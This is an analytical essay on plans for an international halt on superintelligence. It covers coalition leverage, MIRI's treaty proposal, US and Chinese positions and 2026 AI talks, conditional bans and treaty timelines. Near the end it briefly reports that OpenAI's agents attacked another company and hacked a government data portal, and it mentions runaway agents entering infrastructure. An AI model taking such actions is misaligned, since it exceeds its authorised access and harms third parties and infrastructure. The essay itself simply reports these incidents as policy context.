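Suppose, with invented figures, that a country's sales to the United States are worth 12% of its economic output and its sales to the rest of the coalition are worth 5%. If Washington threatens to close its market, the coalition can threaten to close its own markets if the country gives in, but that puts less than half as much trade at risk. The coalition could outweigh Washington's threat only if it also controlled something the country couldn't get elsewhere, or if the other members compensated the country for its losses.

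One of the plan's authors called this a good point that the first version of the proposal had not addressed. He suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect, but these penalties would face the limit in the example. His better answer was that the coalition needs members deeply convinced of the danger. A government would be hard to buy off if it thought that, even in the best case, superintelligence would leave its country effectively dismantled under American domination. The government that signs may believe this, but the next election could bring in one that doesn't.

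Recent experience suggests little solidarity. Asialink's *The promise of a middle-power alliance* recalls that the Trump administration imposed tariffs of 50% on Brazil over the trial of its former president, Jair Bolsonaro, and that most American allies said nothing. It concludes that middle powers need to unite, and thinks that doing so would give them considerable leverage. The Toda Peace Institute instead expects coalitions among middle powers to produce "inertia and more chaos", and would rather these countries used their existing leverage with Washington while waiting for American politics to recover. Neither was writing about a ban on superintelligence, which would require more of its members than a joint protest about tariffs.

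Leicht doubts that even a united coalition would succeed. He sees no way that an American government would let another country dictate its AI policy, because the issue is polarised, defying foreign pressure easily wins political support at home, and Washington considers control over its own AI strategically necessary. He calls the middle-powers paper admirably honest about what success would take, which he describes as threatening to sabotage a former ally's critical digital infrastructure.

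The same critic argued that if American or Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was two to five years away, they would accept enormous economic losses for a chance at decisive advantage. The plan's author agreed that this was reasonable and said it was why the plan includes a right to self-defence. He would be surprised if the coalition formed early enough never to need its penalties. In the worse scenarios, he hopes economic measures would slow the superpowers while middle powers prepared to deter them militarily, which he thinks has a good chance of working. Britain and France have nuclear weapons, but most middle powers don't, and many rely on the United States for their defence, so they would have to replace American protection before they could threaten the United States.

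### Threatening states with nuclear weapons

An attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of war that arms control exists to prevent. MIRI proposes to address this by putting the most dangerous rivals on the same side. Its paper *The Coalition* (2025) presents the agreement as a defensive military alliance against an urgent common threat, and gives historical examples of enemies who formed such alliances. MIRI prefers this comparison to the usual one with non-proliferation treaties, which it considers flawed. In such an alliance, the United States and China would not have to threaten each other with strikes and could turn their attention to third countries.

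A reader commenting on *The Coalition* draws a similar distinction. They consider a fight between the United States and China over AI very risky, but think it much less risky for the two countries to keep the technology from everyone further behind, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. This is plausible for most countries, but Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea also have nuclear weapons, and any of them could refuse to join.

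Yudkowsky has been blunter about this than MIRI's draft. He has argued that countries should be willing to destroy a data centre whose AI might kill everyone on Earth, even if it belongs to a nuclear power that has not signed. He has also argued that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs, because a nuclear war would leave survivors, unlike superintelligence. He has said that he did not propose nuclear strikes on countries that refuse to sign.

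Whether a government would accept that reasoning depends on how likely it thinks superintelligence is to cause extinction. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an outside project has a 20% chance of building superintelligence, and that a strike would cut this to 10% but carry a 10% risk of a nuclear war one third as bad as extinction. That war risk is equivalent to 3.3 percentage points of extinction risk. A leader who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone with 95% probability would order the strike, expecting it to remove 9.5 points of risk. A leader who accepts the 15% risk of catastrophe used by Roussel and colleagues would expect it to remove only 1.5 points, and would not order it.

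The target can make the same calculation. If it thinks the coalition's leaders are closer to 15% than to 95%, it has good reason to doubt the threat and continue. A coalition that misjudged its own members' fear could then have to choose between a strike it did not want and a treaty that nobody took seriously.

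## Whether the United States and China would join

A coalition led by the United States and China could put strong pressure on almost any other state, but a coalition without them would have little leverage over either. Every halt plan therefore needs both governments to accept the limits eventually, and the plans describe three ways this could happen.

The United States could ban superintelligence first and then seek a global agreement. Congress would have to pass the ban, and the president would have to sign it unless two thirds of each chamber overrode a veto. The law would have to outlast the next few elections. Scher and colleagues think China could then take the lead in about six months, and it would have to prefer a joint halt to that chance. It would also have to believe that the ban covered the American military.

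Under MIRI's plan, the United States and China would agree to the treaty at the outset. Their leaders would have to conclude at about the same time that neither country could control superintelligence. They would also have to let each other's inspectors into their data centres and halt development together. The US Senate would have to approve the treaty. A president could make a weaker agreement without the Senate, but a successor could drop it just as easily.

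The middle-powers plan would put pressure on the United States and China from outside. Its coalition would have to reach its thresholds, survive American offers to individual members, and control something that both countries need. One of the two would then have to give in without knowing whether the other would follow. If they gave in together, the result would be the same deal that MIRI wants as a first step.

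### The American position

President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that people had to watch.

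Trump uses "superintelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House claimed China had agreed to use the term too. So by setting up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", the administration is not agreeing to discuss what the halt plans would ban. The usage may also make it harder to persuade officials in Washington to support the plans, because they could take a ban on superintelligence to mean a ban on AI.

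Trump's statements are not entirely consistent. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said both leaders wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He may have meant rules that each country sets for itself.

The rules he has accepted at home are voluntary. On 29 September 2026 he signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce the promise. The auditors might one day be useful to a regulator, but the accord does not limit what the companies may train.

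Some members of Congress want much more. In a social media post in November 2026, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027. Her party gained from Republican losses in that month's midterm elections. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding him would take two thirds of both chambers, far more support than one representative's post shows. An American ban before then would probably need Trump to change his mind.

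### The Chinese position

China's official statements sound more favourable to international rules. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI and the resulting system to be fair to all countries. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing Xinhua, reports that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

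The halt plans also aim for human control, but their conclusion is that nobody should build superintelligence because nobody could control it. The Chinese government has not drawn that conclusion or called for a halt in its main proposals. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls for testing, risk levels and a bigger voice for developing countries. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, with headquarters in Shanghai, largely to spread the benefits of AI.

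The 2023 initiative also opposes forming exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI, and using technological monopolies to disrupt the supply chain. A coalition that withheld chips from non-parties would do both. China might accept such a rule if it helped to write it, as it would under MIRI's draft, but it could cite the initiative to object if a coalition of American allies imposed the rule.

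The middle-powers coalition would also compete with China for members. It needs large developing countries to meet its population threshold, and Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. A government that has just gained access to Chinese technology would risk losing that access by joining a coalition against China's AI programme.

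A halt would benefit China, which is behind, by ending the risk that the United States pulls far ahead. But MIRI's draft lets existing models stay in use, so American users would keep the better ones, and Chinese officials might see the treaty as a way to freeze the American lead. American officials have given them reason to suspect this. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks for Washington, said after the Shenzhen meeting that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to chips.

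### Talks about incidents

The United States and China are now talking about AI, which they were not doing a year earlier. During Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold a formal dialogue. According to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026), both governments worry about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. Such misuse is a much easier subject than a halt, because both governments can act against criminals without restraining their own leading developers.

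The teams first met in September, during trade consultations. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), in China Daily, calls their exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. At their summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel to warn each other of AI incidents. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that they set the next exchange for 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri suggested in the Chinese business outlet Caixin that this exchange should cover what developers must do before they release a system.

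Bessent described the American agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese side gave more detail through Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to state television. In its article, 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, lists three subjects:

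- what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control over a model;
- which incidents each country must report, how quickly, and what happens if it does not;
- how to give China a full part in the discussion and let more countries be heard.

Neither agenda includes a limit on training. An incident channel is useful because both countries expect to keep developing AI and want to avoid an accidental war. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche, who points out that it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not attacking if runaway AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. A hotline would help with that, but it would not stop a company from training the next model, and it could slightly weaken the case for a halt if it made racing feel safer.

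The main result from Shenzhen was an agreement between the two leaders, reported by Bessent, that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. A government could keep both promises while training a superintelligence, and Bessent said the Shenzhen agreement had nothing to do with competition.

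Still, some of this work would be useful for a halt. A treaty would need an agreed definition of "serious loss of control", and a country that reports its own incidents gets used to admitting failures to a rival. The talks so far cover part of the first stage of MIRI's six-stage path. The two sides have a dialogue and have agreed to set up a hotline, but they have not made a joint promise about AI-driven cyberattacks or started joint work on verification.

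Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty on AI was "very, very unlikely" any time soon. He thinks Trump feels free to talk with China because Trump is confident that the United States is ahead. But Chinese commentators, according to Asia Times, say Washington asked for the talks because it fears that China is pulling ahead. If each side believes the other is negotiating out of weakness or complacency, neither has much reason to offer a large concession.

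The choice of negotiators also suits a smaller agreement. Bessent and his counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, run the trade talks, so they could exchange limits on AI for tariff cuts or chips. But this ties the AI dialogue to a trade truce that lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and a quarrel over farm exports could interrupt both.

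### Why support for pacing is not support for a ban

Pressure to slow down has also come from AI companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to accept such evaluators too, and that Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down.

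Amodei also argued, in a passage Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. With a six-month lead, American companies could stop for six months, or work at three quarters of China's speed for two years. *A Narrow Path* asks for a 20-year halt, which is 40 times that lead.

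Amodei would also use export controls to keep that lead as large as possible, so that companies have more time to spend on safety. This may make pacing possible in the short run, but it also gives China a reason to think that American calls for restraint are a way of staying ahead, which makes a joint halt less likely.

Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that any lead would seem large enough. On a visit to Washington, she heard several people say that the United States should get further ahead so that it could slow down comfortably. When she asked how far ahead it needed to be, nobody had a clear answer.

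She thinks the reason is largely psychological. Measures of general AI ability have consistently put Chinese models months behind, so people who fear that China is winning point to its other strengths, such as researchers and electricity. Qian finds these arguments weak. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and electricity can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks.

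If Qian is right, an American government could slow down without losing much, but it probably won't believe this. Better information might help. It would not be enough for a halt, though, because even a government that knew the exact size of its lead would lose it by halting while China continued. Amodei warns about Chinese projects that do not slow down, so his argument could support a longer pause if China paused too. That would be closer to MIRI's plan than to an American ban.

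Supporters of pacing also usually expect the companies to build very advanced AI eventually. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control alongside a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. ControlAI holds a similar view, but Wang wanted AI researchers to leave the "default path" and build technology that gives people more autonomy. He did not call for a ban, though Ansari, who reposted his essay, did.

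### Laws that take effect only if rivals pass the same ones

Amodei's limit and the trouble with an American ban both come from the fear that a country will stop alone. A legislature could respond with a conditional ban on superintelligence, which would take effect only when named rivals had adopted the same ban. American law already allows something similar. In 1892 the Supreme Court upheld a tariff act that required the president to put duties on goods from countries he found were treating American exports unfairly.

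The frightened government in the earlier invented example illustrates the advantage of a conditional ban. It saw a 50% risk of extinction if its rival built superintelligence and a 30% risk if it did so itself. Suppose it thinks there is only a 10% chance that the rival will stop. Its risk is then 45% if it bans superintelligence outright and 30% if it races. Under a conditional ban, it stops if the rival stops and races otherwise, so its risk is 27%. The conditional ban is less risky than racing however small the chance that the rival stops, so the government no longer needs to believe that its rival will probably stop.

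But the law may have no effect on the rival. A state gives up nothing until the law takes effect, so passing it is as weak a signal as any other ban that requires little sacrifice. AI companies might not oppose it if they were sure that China would never meet its condition. In the situation that Roussel and colleagues call "Trust", where both states want a joint halt and each fears halting alone, conditional laws could be enough. But if the rival would rather race, the law gives it no reason to change its mind.

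The European Union made an offer of this kind before the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference. It promised to cut emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable efforts. It never judged that they had, and the 30% target never took effect.

It also matters which rivals a conditional law names. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can enter into force only after 44 named states have ratified it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and it was still not in force three decades later. The treaty has still had some value, since only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025. But its inspectors cannot make on-site visits until it enters into force, and a halt on AI would depend much more on inspections. A conditional AI law that named only China would leave developers free to move to other countries,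 and each additional country named would give another government a veto.

The wording could also cause a deadlock. If the American ban took effect only once a Chinese ban was in force, and the Chinese ban only once the American one was, neither would ever start. To avoid this, each law would have to depend on the other country passing its law, and both would have to start on the same date. This would still not satisfy a cautious government, because a rival could pass a ban and ignore it, as the Soviet Union ignored the treaty on biological weapons. The condition should therefore include inspections, which the two governments would have to agree on before either law took effect.

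None of the halt plans proposes such a national law. The "conditional" treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* depends on whether the AI is safe enough, not on what a rival does. The middle-powers plan depends on participation, but any states can count toward its 20% thresholds. The closest proposal is Leahy and Alfour's, in which agreements on precursors would start once a critical mass of states had joined. Aguirre suggests a pause that the United States could lift if others refused, but this would instead start in force, so the first country would bear the burden.

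A conditional law would probably do more if parts of it applied at once. A country could register its chips, train inspectors and prepare its data centres to shut down, leaving only the ban for later. These steps would take money and effort, so they would be better evidence of concern, and they would let the halt start quickly. The country could also restrict chip sales to states that refused to pass the same law. This would put pressure on states that need to import chips, which the condition alone does not do, though China already faces American restrictions and has not agreed to anything.

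### How long treaties have taken

Even if a first national ban led to a treaty, the treaty might come too late. The table shows how long three earlier treaties took, counting from the first step by a single country. The last column assumes that a country takes the same kind of step on AI in January 2027 and that the process then takes as long as it did before.

| Treaty | First step by one country | Opened for signature | Entered into force | Near-universal membership | An AI treaty at this speed |
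|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | The United States renounces the weapons, November 1969 | 2.4 years later | 5.3 years | 48 years (180 parties) | In force in spring 2032 |
| Montreal Protocol | The United States bans most aerosols that use CFCs, March 1978 | 9.5 years later | 10.8 years | 31.5 years (every UN member) | In force in late 2037 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Ireland proposes limits at the UN, October 1958 | 9.7 years later | 11.4 years | 36.5 years (178 parties) | In force in spring 2038 |

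The ozone case is closest to ControlAI's sequence because it began with a national ban. The nuclear case didn't begin with one, since Ireland had no nuclear weapons to give up.

Forecasts of AI progress vary far more than these treaty times. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was about a 60% chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder. At the pace of any of the three precedents, a treaty would not be in force by then. Only the pace of the convention on biological weapons would produce a text ready to sign by that date, and it would miss the date by some months if the first step came in 2027. In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. At the fastest of the three speeds, a treaty would enter into force about half a year before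 that.

The slower forecasts leave more time for a treaty. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that its experts' median date for AI that outperforms top professionals in nearly all non-physical occupations is 2050, assuming it arrives this century. All three treaties would be in force by then, though none would be near-universal. These forecasts also concern human-level AI or automated research, and superintelligence might come soon afterwards or take decades longer. ControlAI's step-by-step approach is much more plausible to someone who accepts the Forecasting Research Institute's dates than to someone who accepts Clark's, even though those who expect Clark's dates have the most reason to want a halt.

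A halt could start without near-universal membership, because a few countries have most of the chips, but it would need China. China joined all three treaties after they entered into force: the Biological Weapons Convention nine years later, in 1984; the Montreal Protocol two years later, in 1991; and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty 22 years later, in 1992. For most of that time China was poorer and had less influence over the terms, so it might move faster now. But the record is a reason to prefer MIRI's order, in which China helps write the agreement, to a plan in which others write it and wait for China to join.

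### Agreement in a crisis

Governments can move much faster after a scare. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, speaking to VOA about military AI, expects repeated deadly mistakes until a catastrophic one "forces everyone to reconsider". If a halt came about this way, how long treaties usually take would matter less than what governments could agree on in a few weeks.

States have concluded treaties quickly after a crisis before. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union finished negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks, partly because their experts had been arguing about detection since 1958. The treaty was in force by October. After the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in April 1986, governments brought a convention into force within six months. It requires countries to tell each other about nuclear accidents,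 but it did not close any reactors.

The AI incidents of summer 2026 have had a similar result so far. OpenAI's agents attacked another company and hacked into an Australian government data portal, and by the end of September Washington and Beijing had agreed on an incident channel. A worse accident might persuade them to go further, particularly if it showed that developers in both countries had lost control. But if one country's AI damaged the other's power grid, the damaged country might mistake the accident for an attack, and the crisis could worsen relations between them.

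National preparation would help in a crisis. A country with registered chips and trained inspectors could start a halt within days, and two countries with matching conditional laws would already have the text of an agreement. This is probably the best argument for ControlAI's early campaigns even if no other state follows a first ban, because lawmakers who have already debated a ban can act before the alarm fades. In November 2026, though, American and Chinese officials were jointly preparing rules on testing models and reporting incidents. If a crisis came soon, those rules would be the easiest for both governments to sign.
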